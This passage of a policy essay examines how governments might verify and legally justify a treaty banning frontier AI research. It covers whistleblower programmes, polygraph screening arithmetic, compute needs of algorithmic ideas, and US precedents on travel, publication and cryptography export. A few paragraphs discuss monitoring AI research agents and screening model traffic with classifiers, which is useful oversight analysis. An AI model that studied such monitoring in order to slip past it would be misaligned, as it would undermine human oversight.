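Jurisdiction is a harder problem than the number of researchers. The American government can't interview a researcher in Hangzhou or inspect a laptop there. If it stopped research only at home, the work would continue in China. A treaty between the two countries could deal with much of this, which is why Scher and colleagues start with those countries. Without a treaty, a large vetting programme in California would achieve little.

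Defining the banned research seems the hardest of the three, because the other two depend on it. If the ban covers only the training of frontier models, a few thousand people would need to be watched. If it covers any method that cuts the compute needed for training, it includes work by university departments, chip companies and hobbyists. Suppose a hospital researcher finds a way to train a model on a tenth as many X-ray images. This would be useful in medicine, but the same method might work on text. Somebody would have to decide whether the hospital had broken the law, perhaps before anyone had tried the method on a general model.

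### What the draft treaty would require

Scher and colleagues address the problem of defining restricted research mainly by proposing a body that would keep deciding what counts. Their treaty would create an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, with a technical body beneath it. The technical body's Research Controls division would sort restricted research into "controlled" research, which people could do if they accepted monitoring, and "prohibited" research, which no one could do and no country could fund, host, teach or publish.

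Restricted research would include better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips or chipmaking methods. Work on a particular application would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. The division could change these boundaries as the field changed. It would need that power because nobody can list in advance the discoveries that will matter, but a lawful project could then become unlawful halfway through.

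The treaty would also limit training. Besides capping whole training runs, it would prohibit post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP, as MIRI's *Summary* explains. So it would not rely only on watching people.

Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules to them and punish violations. The agency would also need a secure way for people to report banned discoveries they had made by accident. This is sensible, because Baker and Hamilton found that frightened staff at Los Alamos stopped reporting mistakes, and an AI researcher who expected prison for an accidental result would have good reason to hide it.

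The United States and China would check on each other's researchers by interviewing people who had worked on restricted topics, tracking where those people were employed, and placing auditors inside selected organisations. The Moscow science centre, which paid weapons scientists for civilian work, is a nuclear precedent for tracking scientists' employment.

Inspectors could also visit a suspected site within 24 hours of a request from the council, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But the council would have to approve each visit by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would itself arouse suspicion, and both countries would keep using their own intelligence services. The veto is still a serious weakness in a treaty meant for states that don't trust each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state no right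 to refuse such a visit, though no member has yet asked for one.

### The 28 mechanisms

Scher's 2026 paper takes the draft treaty as given and catalogues 28 mechanisms, in four groups, that governments could use to verify the ban on research.

| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations |
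| Declared organisations (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; education; record-keeping; tests of models for unexplained gains; controlled workplaces |
| Declared chips (5) | Review of training methods; monitoring of what people ask models to do; review of training data; monitoring for forbidden experiments; limiting chips to approved models |
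| Spread of capabilities (3) | Preventing AI that can do AI research; stopping such AI from spreading; protecting algorithms and data |

The catalogue lists options, and Scher does not recommend all of them. Some mechanisms need years of technical work before they can be used. Five of the mechanisms, such as education, make violations less likely but do not reveal them, so they are not verification in the usual sense. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding secret projects, and automated checks to work best inside organisations that have declared themselves.

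### Finding a secret project

A whistleblower programme could copy the one at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government laboratory would pay no penalty, so the treaty's members would have to fund the rewards. The draft treaty would also cancel any secrecy agreement that stopped an employee from reporting a violation, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

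The chance that somebody reports a secret AI project depends heavily on its size. About one in 750 of the technical staff at Los Alamos is known to have spied for the Soviet Union. If each member of a secret AI project independently had the same chance of reporting it, a project with 3,000 people would have a 98 per cent chance of exposure. With 356 people, the size of DeepSeek's pool of authors, the chance would be 38 per cent, and with 31 it would be 4 per cent.

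A large reward could raise these chances a lot, since the Soviet spies mostly worked for an ideology and risked execution or prison. Fear could lower them just as much. Asylum matters most in the countries where researchers would find it hardest to accept. China already requires some AI specialists' spouses and children to get approval for trips abroad, so a researcher there might have to leave them behind to escape.

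Interviews have a similar difficulty. Under the draft treaty, a researcher's own government may oversee an interview to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers. That protects the researcher from pressure or recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. But someone who works on a secret state project is unlikely to mention it with an official from that state in the room. Interviews would probably work better for checking small facts, such as why a well-known specialist has stopped publishing or who now pays that person's salary.

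Intelligence agencies would look for the same signs from outside, along with chip purchases and unusual hiring. Scher admits that AI research is harder to spot than a nuclear programme, because data centres and chips are its only substantial physical inputs. Police could also run sting operations, in which an agent pretends to recruit for a forbidden project. These might hinder such projects more by making researchers suspicious of real offers than through arrests.

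### Watching declared researchers

Organisations and individuals whose legal work resembled forbidden research would have to declare themselves and accept closer monitoring. This would clearly cover OpenAI and Anthropic. They could keep serving their existing models but could not try to build more capable ones. Most of their researchers would then be doing work very close to the forbidden research, with the same tools.

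AI researchers would register their plans with inspectors before starting. The main benefit is that honest people would find out early if a project was forbidden, and anyone who then did the work anyway could hardly claim to have misunderstood. The drawback is that researchers often don't know where a project will lead, so the plan they register may have little to do with the result a few months later.

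Resident auditors would work full time inside the most important organisations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But a reactor is easier to inspect, because an inspector can see its equipment and read its instruments. An auditor at an AI company would face a huge amount of constantly changing code, much of which only its authors understand well. The company could also let an AI system read all of the code and report only suspected violations, which would protect its secrets. Inspectors would have to check that the system saw everything and that nobody had tampered with it.

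Software on work computers would record what researchers did. Many companies and secret government offices already use such software, but giving outside inspectors control of it would be new. The software can't record what someone does on a personal computer at home, so Scher also considers making high-risk researchers work in secure rooms without their own devices. These rooms would resemble the technical area at Los Alamos, except that the researchers could go home in the evening.

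Researchers would submit their results to the treaty's inspectors before publishing. This would change the habits of a field where code is often developed in public before a paper exists. The inspectors would also have many papers to read. Tsinghua University alone had 332 accepted at the 2026 conference that The Star describes. Automatic screening could handle the volume, but it would have to recognise important ideas that no model had yet used, which experts often fail to do.

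An organisation could also have five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden research was under way. This takes little effort and gives honest staff an opportunity to object. Scher concedes that it would do little against a highly competent violator, who could choose which employees signed.

### How far research might fall

These measures don't need to catch everyone, because most people and companies obey serious laws. Investors would leave a field that had become criminal, and few employees would risk prison for a research result. Scher informally estimates that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

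This estimate is a guess, but a useful one. It would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 people from a starting population of 30,000. Three thousand is far more than DeepSeek's whole pool of authors, although these people would be scattered, short of chips and unable to publish.

How much a cut in research effort slows progress depends on how much each additional researcher contributes. If compute needs fall threefold a year, they take about 4.2 years to fall from the treaty's upper training threshold to its lower one. If progress were proportional to effort, cutting effort to 10 per cent would stretch this to 42 years. But ten times as many researchers probably don't make ten times as much progress, because they duplicate one another's work. If progress rose only with the square root of effort, the same cut would stretch the 4.2 years to about 13.

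Either delay would be very valuable to people who want time to make AI safe. The second is more realistic, but even that assumes the remaining researchers are of average ability. Those who stayed might be the most committed, or the ones a government had secretly chosen to protect.

### How many innocent people a screen would flag

Any method that screens a large group for a few violators will also flag innocent people. The best-known calculation of this is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which examined whether the Energy Department should use lie detectors to look for spies at its weapons laboratories.

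The council imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports. If the test were set to catch eight of the ten spies, it would also fail 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 16 per cent. If it were set to fail only 39 loyal employees, it would miss eight of the ten spies.

Applying the same rates to 30,000 AI researchers, of whom 30 are breaking a ban, gives the following.

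| | Test set to catch most violators | Test set to spare the innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Violators caught | 24 | 6 |
| Violators missed | 6 | 24 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 4,800 | about 120 |
| Share of flagged people who are guilty | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |

The test is not accurate enough in either column to justify punishing anyone on the result alone. The council thought that if agencies used the test at all, they should treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further. If one investigator needed a month to clear each person, 4,800 people would take 400 years of work. The government's clearance system already has a milder version of this problem. Its backlog of follow-up investigations prompted by continuous vetting rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026.

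This kind of screen works better when more people are breaking the law, so it is least useful when the ban is working well. If 3,000 of the 30,000 were violators, the sensitive test would catch 2,400 and wrongly flag about 4,300, so more than a third of those flagged would be guilty.

A real polygraph would do worse. The council drew its accuracy figures from 57 studies, nearly all about specific events such as a staged theft, where the person being tested knows what the question means. Screening uses general questions, so the examiner and the person being tested need clear rules about what counts as a "yes". An AI researcher asked about restricted research may not know the honest answer, because the line between restricted and permitted research is uncertain.

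The council also cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react to the test as liars do. Researchers born in China, who have faced years of official suspicion, could therefore fail more often than their colleagues even when they tell the truth. Tests might still deter some people or prompt confessions, especially from those who believe that polygraphs work. The council accepted this benefit but warned that agencies that believe in polygraphs could become careless about other precautions.

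The same arithmetic applies to automatic code review. If 30,000 researchers each submitted ten changes a week, a system that wrongly flagged one harmless change in a thousand would produce about 15,600 false alarms a year. Screening researchers' work is still much more promising than screening the researchers themselves, because inspectors can reread flagged code, run it and ask its author to explain it. They have no comparable way to check a failed polygraph.

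### Research that needs few chips

Inspectors will most easily notice a forbidden project if it needs a large data centre, but many important ideas did not need one. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. For each improvement, it estimates how much compute the original researchers needed for their published experiments.

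About half of the 36 would have been possible with eight or fewer H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be tested without a full training run. All the training runs in the original transformer paper used a total of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second could repeat them in 28 hours.

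The draft treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored chips is twice the capacity in Barnett's example. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which most individuals couldn't afford but a small company or university group easily could. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight. To stop research on this scale, a government would have to rely on watching people or deterring them by law.

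The study probably understates how hard secret research is. It counts only the experiments that appeared in each paper, leaving out failed attempts and the later work of showing that an idea still helps in a large model. It also leaves out the private discoveries of companies such as OpenAI and Google. The compute behind a typical new idea was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide.

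Other limitations of Barnett's study point the opposite way. Barnett did not study post-training, which usually took less compute at the time, and researchers who had few chips would learn to use them more carefully. They would also choose different problems, so a cap on compute might steer them toward the kind of progress that inspectors find hardest to detect.

It may be most useful to check for new ideas when someone tries to use them on a large scale. Industry researchers say that many methods that work in small experiments fail in big ones, so a secret group would eventually want a large cluster. Inspectors could review the code for every big training run and look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. This would not stop a state with a hidden data centre, but it would make a discovery much less valuable to everyone else, and nobody would have to watch the person who made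 it.

### When AI does the research

All these controls assume that people are doing the research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In an October filing to investors, the company said Claude had written more than 90 per cent of the code it added in September. Scher and colleagues had written in November 2025 that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves, a judgement that went out of date within a year.

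The 26 per cent is one company's estimate, based on ratings by its own models. By that estimate, people still led about three-quarters of the work, so removing them would have slowed Anthropic a great deal in August 2026. But the share rose that far in six months, and it could pass half well before two governments had negotiated a treaty. Skilled people would then no longer be the scarce resource, and a register of 30,000 names would protect against much less.

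Automation also undermines the estimate of how far effort would fall. If a ban cut the number of active researchers by 90 per cent, but AI made each remaining researcher ten times as productive, total effort would be unchanged. A group of 31 people could then do the work of 310 and be no more likely to produce a whistleblower than it would be without AI. The group would need chips to run the AI as well as to test its ideas, but Scher notes that running a model takes relatively few.

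Governments would have to control AI systems as well as researchers. They could require monitored chips to run only approved models, or require developers to limit how good a model becomes at AI research. One version of the second rule would cap computer code at 5 per cent of a model's training data and require tests of the finished model's research ability. Both rules would have worked better before models capable of AI research existed. Anyone who already has a copy of a capable model can run it on an unmonitored chip, and nobody can yet reliably prove that a model lacks an ability.

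Scher sees one advantage in automation, because closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring a person. An inspector can read everything a research agent writes without intruding on a researcher's private life. But the advantage is smaller than it looks, because people use the same models for ordinary work and private questions. Automatic classifiers would have to screen users' messages as well as the models' replies to catch forbidden research, which would extend some form of surveillance from tens of thousands of researchers to everyone who uses a monitored model.

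## Would such controls be lawful and acceptable?

Even if governments could watch AI researchers closely enough to enforce a ban, most have never agreed to one. American weapons scientists chose government work, applied for a clearance and signed secrecy terms, and they could resign. Someone who trains models at a private company or studies them at a university has usually made no such commitment to the government.

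### What consent can justify

American courts enforce promises of secrecy strictly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam. When he joined in 1968, he had agreed to show the agency anything he wrote about it before publication, but he did not show it the book. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained nothing classified. The majority held that this did not matter and awarded the government all his profits from the book, for which he had already received about $60,000 in advances.

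The three dissenting justices compared Snepp's agreement to a private employer's ban on working for a competitor, which courts enforce only within limits. The majority answered that private employment law had no bearing on a contract the CIA had made to carry out its legal duties.

That answer also limits how far the case applies to AI companies. An engineer's secrecy agreement is with her employer, which can enforce or waive it, and gives the government no right to read her papers. The majority added that the CIA could have placed reasonable limits on its staff even without an agreement, but this covers only the government's own employees. It would therefore be much more useful to a government that had taken over an AI laboratory than to one that wanted to regulate a private laboratory.

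A government could ask AI researchers for similar promises in return for something they want, such as classified intelligence about threats or time on government computers. Researchers could decline, but they would have fewer alternatives as more laboratories adopted the terms. A physicist who did not want a Q clearance could do other physics, whereas an AI researcher would have to give up frontier work if every laboratory with enough chips imposed the same conditions.

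Controls on AI researchers could be acceptable without their consent, because most laws bind people who never agreed to them. In 1998, after the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law applying the convention's rules to private companies. The rules on Restricted Data also bind a physicist who has signed nothing. Weapons scientists' consent justifies requiring more of them than the law requires of everyone else, such as reports on their friendships and holidays. A government should need a stronger reason to control people who have not consented, and it should regulate their work rather than their private lives.

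### Stopping someone from leaving

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state can restrict this right only by law, and only when necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interpreted that exception strictly in 1999. It said that a restriction must be proportionate and the least intrusive that would work, and that a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because they know state secrets. On this reading, requiring every AI researcher to get permission to travel would break the treaty. An order against one researcher who planned to continue banned work abroad might be allowed if a published law set out the grounds and no milder measure would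 work.

The treaty offers weak protection in practice. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1973 but kept refusing exit visas for years. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that people could not rely on its main articles directly in American courts.

Americans therefore depend mostly on their own Constitution, which protects foreign travel less than they might expect. *Kent v. Dulles* stopped officials from refusing passports over beliefs, but the government can still act on what a person does. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Haig v. Agee* (1981) concerned Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who had publicly identified hundreds of people as CIA staff to drive them out of the countries where they worked. Gunmen had attacked some of the people and organisations he or his collaborators named. The State Department revoked his passport in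 December 1979 under a rule covering conduct abroad likely to cause "serious damage" to national security or foreign policy.

The Court upheld the decision by seven votes to two. The majority called the freedom to travel abroad "subordinate to national security and foreign policy considerations". It also accepted that the government could revoke Agee's passport before a hearing, as long as it gave him its reasons and offered him a prompt hearing afterwards. It did not decide whether the Constitution required even that. Agee was already living in West Germany. Losing a passport would have a greater effect on an American living in the United States, because since 1978 it has generally been illegal for Americans to leave the country without one, even in peacetime.

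Agee's case was unusually easy for the government because he conceded, for the purposes of the case, that he was causing serious damage, so no court had to test the claim. An AI researcher who wants to attend a conference in Singapore would be in a very different position. A closer comparison is a physicist called Dayton, who wanted to do experimental research in India in the 1950s. The State Department refused him a passport, citing his links to Communists and to people it suspected of belonging to the Rosenberg spy ring. He won his case in 1958, on the same day as Kent, because the department's findings described his associations but no harmful conduct.

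In 1964 the Supreme Court struck down the passport ban on members of Communist organisations, objecting to its assumption that every member would do harm abroad. A law that denied passports to everyone who can train a frontier model would rest on a similar assumption. A dangerous skill is a better reason for concern than party membership, but the law would still stop thousands of people from going on holiday. American courts would probably reject a ban on the whole profession but uphold an order against a researcher who had announced plans to build superintelligence in a country outside the treaty.

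These cases also have little bearing on foreign researchers, who travel on their own countries' passports. To keep them in the United States, the government would need to order each one not to leave, as it did with Qian Xuesen.

### Publishing and teaching

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means preventing publication instead of punishing it afterwards. The best-known attempt to do this with a nuclear secret began in February 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* sent the Energy Department an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data, although Morland said he had used only public sources.

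In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Robert Warren, a federal district judge in Wisconsin, stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing the technical parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that some of the material was public, but found that no public source correctly described the type of design used in American weapons. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one faster by helping it avoid approaches that don't work.

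Warren relied on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later judge could correct that mistake, whereas nobody could undo a nuclear war that publication might contribute to. People who want to ban research toward superintelligence reason in much the same way.

The order failed to keep the secret. Other people found the main ideas in published sources, and newspapers printed their letters. The government dropped the case, an appeals court cancelled the order, and the magazine published the article in November 1979, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of the First Amendment. The entry also says that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent, which seems too strong because no higher court ruled on his reasoning. Scher and colleagues,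 who cite the rules on Restricted Data as a model for their draft treaty, describe the constitutional question as unresolved.

A government that wanted to stop an AI paper would have a harder case. Warren relied heavily on the Atomic Energy Act, though he said he would have granted the order even without a statute, and Congress has passed no similar law for AI. Most AI papers also add only a little to a gradual trend, so officials would struggle to show that any one of them threatened direct and immediate harm. They would have the best chance against a paper that explained how to train a dangerous system on a handful of chips.

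Some of the draft treaty's restrictions would therefore face more legal trouble in the United States than others. A cap on the size of training runs regulates what people do with machines and would raise few free-speech problems. Limits on small experiments are harder to classify, because running an experiment is conduct, but scientists do it to learn and publish. The treaty's ban on publishing and teaching prohibited research limits speech directly. Signing a treaty would not remove the problem, since the Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

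American policy also favours leaving basic science open. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel examined fears that the Soviet Union was benefiting from American research, and concluded that very little of the benefit came from universities and open publication. In 1985 President Reagan adopted a policy, NSDD-189, that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control of federally funded research, the government is supposed to classify it. Officials may restrict unclassified federally funded research only if a statute lets them.

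NSDD-189 would protect a university group that publishes new training methods. It would do little for researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic, because it defines fundamental research as work whose results are ordinarily published and shared, and excludes research that companies keep to themselves. It is also only a presidential directive, so a later president could withdraw it and Congress could override it by law.

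### How cryptography escaped control

Cryptography, the science of codes, is the closest precedent for controlling a civilian field. Governments had long dominated it, but in the 1970s university researchers began to publish powerful new methods. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, wrote to the engineering society organising a conference at Cornell University. He warned that publishing or presenting such work might break weapons export rules. The NSA said he had acted on his own.

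The letter frightened people even though it had no legal force. Stanford's lawyers advised the cryptographer Martin Hellman that the university could defend him in court more easily than it could defend his students. At the October conference, he presented their papers himself while they stood beside him.

The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group of academics, convened at the agency's request, recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication, while remaining free to ignore its advice. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. In 1978 the government had put a secrecy order on one of his inventions and withdrawn it after protests. Some researchers took part in the scheme and others refused, and it gradually fell out of use. It seems to have done little harm and not to have slowed the spread of cryptography much.

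Export rules were a more serious obstacle. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him he needed a licence for the program, the academic paper about it and a set of instructions in English. After President Clinton moved the controls to the Commerce Department in 1996, people could export a program printed in a book without a licence, but not the same program on a floppy disk.

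In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The government argued that source code differs from other writing because it can make a computer do something. Judge Betty Fletcher answered that cryptographers use code to explain ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. She said code remains protected even when it also has a practical use.

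The judges did not say that the government could never require a licence. They objected to how this system worked:

- Officials had almost unlimited discretion over whom to refuse.
- They had 90 days to decide or refer a case to the president, who had no deadline.
- A rejected applicant could not go to court.

Under earlier Supreme Court decisions, a licensing system for speech needs a short fixed time limit and quick judicial review, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. These would be sensible tests for any system that reviewed AI papers before publication. The articles on research in Scher and colleagues' draft let researchers ask officials to clarify or change the rules, but set no deadline for an answer and give no right to appeal to a court. Each country would have to add those protections in its own law.

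The ruling never became settled precedent, because in September 1999 a majority of the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case and the court withdrew the opinion. The government then changed its rules, and the case ended without a final answer. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had brought a similar case, partly because he feared the export rules would stop him from admitting foreign students to his course, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. In April 2000 another appeals court ruled in his case that the First Amendment protects source code. LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* reports Junger's view that this made his case the leading one, even though Bernstein had won in the lower courts and Junger had lost.

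Neither decision clearly extends to model weights. Fletcher stressed that people write source code for other people to read, and nobody can read billions of numbers that way. A government could therefore restrict the export of weights with less legal risk than it could restrict the publication of a training method.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department let people put encryption source code on the internet without waiting for a licence, as long as they told the government where it was. The lawsuits and commercial pressure both helped bring this about. American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors that could sell strong encryption, and online shopping depended on strong encryption. AI companies have even more money at stake and would probably press for looser controls too.

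The cryptography precedent supports the view that control of a civilian science will fail once the knowledge is widespread and profitable. It is weaker evidence that failure would be harmless. When the government lost control of cryptography, its spies found some messages harder to read but could look for other ways to get the information. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence, however, think that one failure could kill everyone.

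### Whether the danger justifies it

Scher and colleagues start their moral case from the size of the possible harm, arguing that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They point out that nuclear regulators impose strict rules to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think limits on chips would eventually fail without such restrictions.

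This is a serious argument, but its arithmetic could justify almost any control. With about eight billion people alive, a measure that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. On that reasoning, even imprisoning 30,000 researchers might be justified. A more useful question is how much a particular control adds to the limits on chips, and whether a milder one would work nearly as well. If algorithms improve as fast as most estimates suggest, a ban on the research itself adds a good deal. It would be much harder to show that polygraphs or a general travel ban do.

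Warren's case is a reason for caution. Senior officials told him that publishing one article would substantially increase the spread of hydrogen bombs. The information came out within months, and no country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of it. The officials who fear superintelligence may still be right, but courts should want evidence about the specific thing a government proposes to stop.

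#### Repression

Critics fear that governments would use the controls against people they dislike. Scher lists political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research as possible misuses by officials. The 2025 draft argues that unchecked development is more dangerous to freedom than the controls, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

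That answer is a good reply to people who want no limits on AI, but it is less convincing against those who would accept strict limits on chips and companies and object only to the surveillance of individuals. The powers would also do harm straight away, even if superintelligence were decades off, and some of the governments using them already punish dissent. Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Their draft would also prohibit retaliation against whistleblowers or their families, including restrictions on their movement. China would then have to exempt whistleblowers and their families from its travel approvals, though it is hard to see who could make it do so.

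Severe penalties would make abuse worse. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. One could at least argue for this charge against someone who knowingly runs a secret project. But if officials can change the definition of restricted research, a researcher could face that charge over work that was legal when it began.

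#### Rules that outlast the danger

The draft treaty would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. The proposed conditions for lifting the restrictions include a research field with years of success at making AI systems do what people intend, and leaders could add others, such as a solution to unemployment. Restricted Data controls on nuclear information have lasted since 1946, and each extra condition in the treaty would give officials another reason to keep their powers.

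Supporters can reply that nuclear weapons are still dangerous too, and that a fixed end date would encourage everyone to prepare for a race on that day. This is right about the ban as a whole, but it does not justify keeping an individual under restrictions indefinitely without a fresh decision.

#### Nationality

The draft does not single out any nationality, and both the United States and China would interview researchers. But national agencies would carry it out, and American export law already treats foreign staff differently. Suspicion has already done measurable harm to scientists of Chinese origin, so many people would expect officials to watch them first. The best response is to choose people by the work they have done and to publish figures on whom officials investigate. These steps would expose unfair treatment but not prevent all of it, because officials would still worry most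 about people with family in a rival country.

#### Lost benefits

The treaty would exempt work on particular applications, and its drafters hope it would do negligible damage outside AI, but they admit that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within AI. If more general models would have produced cures sooner, some people would die waiting for them. Supporters reply that extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent. That reply is strong if the risk of extinction is anywhere near 10 per cent, but weak if the risk is tiny.

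Some people who fear superintelligence also object that the ban would slow the research needed to make AI safe. Safety researchers learn a lot by testing capable models, and may need better ones. The treaty's category of "controlled" research could let them continue under monitoring. Whether this worked would depend on how readily officials approved experiments that might also make models more capable.

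#### Watching the machines instead

As AI does more of the research, governments could rely more on monitoring AI systems, which Scher expects to raise fewer objections than monitoring people. Users could still object on free speech grounds, because a person who asks a model to explain a training method is reading and writing, much as Bernstein was. That objection is much weaker when a company runs thousands of agents on its own declared chips with no outside users, so governments should start by monitoring those agents.

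### Which controls people could accept

Some evidence suggests that researchers take the danger seriously. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The people who signed were not a representative sample, and neither figure measures support for controls on researchers. Researchers who want a ban may still oppose limits on their own travel.

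The table below ranks the controls from least to most intrusive. The ranking is a judgement, and people who put more weight on free speech or privacy would order some of the controls differently.

| Control | What the researcher gives up | Conditions that would make it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work in other fields; protected reporting of violations | Nothing, since both are voluntary | Honest administration |
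| Monitoring of AI agents and review of code for large training runs | Some privacy at work | Automatic screening, with people reading only what it flags |
| Vetting and secrecy terms for access to model weights | Private information, by agreement | Written reasons for a refusal and an appeal |
| Registered plans, interviews and resident auditors | Time and independence at work | A clear definition of banned research and quick rulings |
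| A duty to report foreign trips | Privacy about travel | Only for people with specific sensitive knowledge |
| A ban on specified research | A line of work | Narrow scope, regular review and compensation |
| Compulsory review before publication | Freedom to speak | A short deadline, with the government having to persuade a court |
| A travel ban on a named person | Freedom to leave | Evidence of that person's plans, a hearing and a short term |
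| Surveillance at home | Most private life | A warrant based on individual suspicion |
| Exit permission for a whole profession or for families; closed cities | Freedom of movement, without having done anything wrong | None |

Narrow scope would most affect whether the controls are lawful and acceptable, because scope determines how many people need the other protections. That number would rise from a few thousand to far more if a ban on frontier training were extended to every method that saves compute.

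An appeal matters most when officials single out one person. Officials have to disclose enough of the evidence for that person to answer it, which they did not do for Oppenheimer's lawyer, and the appeal has to come quickly enough that they cannot win by delay, as they did with Pauling.

Russia limits travel restrictions to ten years partly because secrets go out of date. If a ban on AI research worked, methods would stop improving, and someone who left the field in the ban's first year might still know the best ones a decade later. Officials would always have a reason to extend that person's restrictions. A term of perhaps a year, renewable only if the government proved its case to a court again, would protect researchers better than a long fixed limit.

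Compensation would make a ban on research fairer and easier to enforce, because people who have lost their income have more reason to join a secret project. American law now offers researchers little. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes property, which could cover a company's chips, but courts rarely treat the loss of a line of work as a taking. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is a better model, since it lets inventors claim compensation for damage caused by a secrecy order. Congress could give AI researchers a similar right. Money would help much less if the restriction were a ban on leaving the country. Qian kept his job at Caltech while he was barred from leaving, but he still left as soon as he could.
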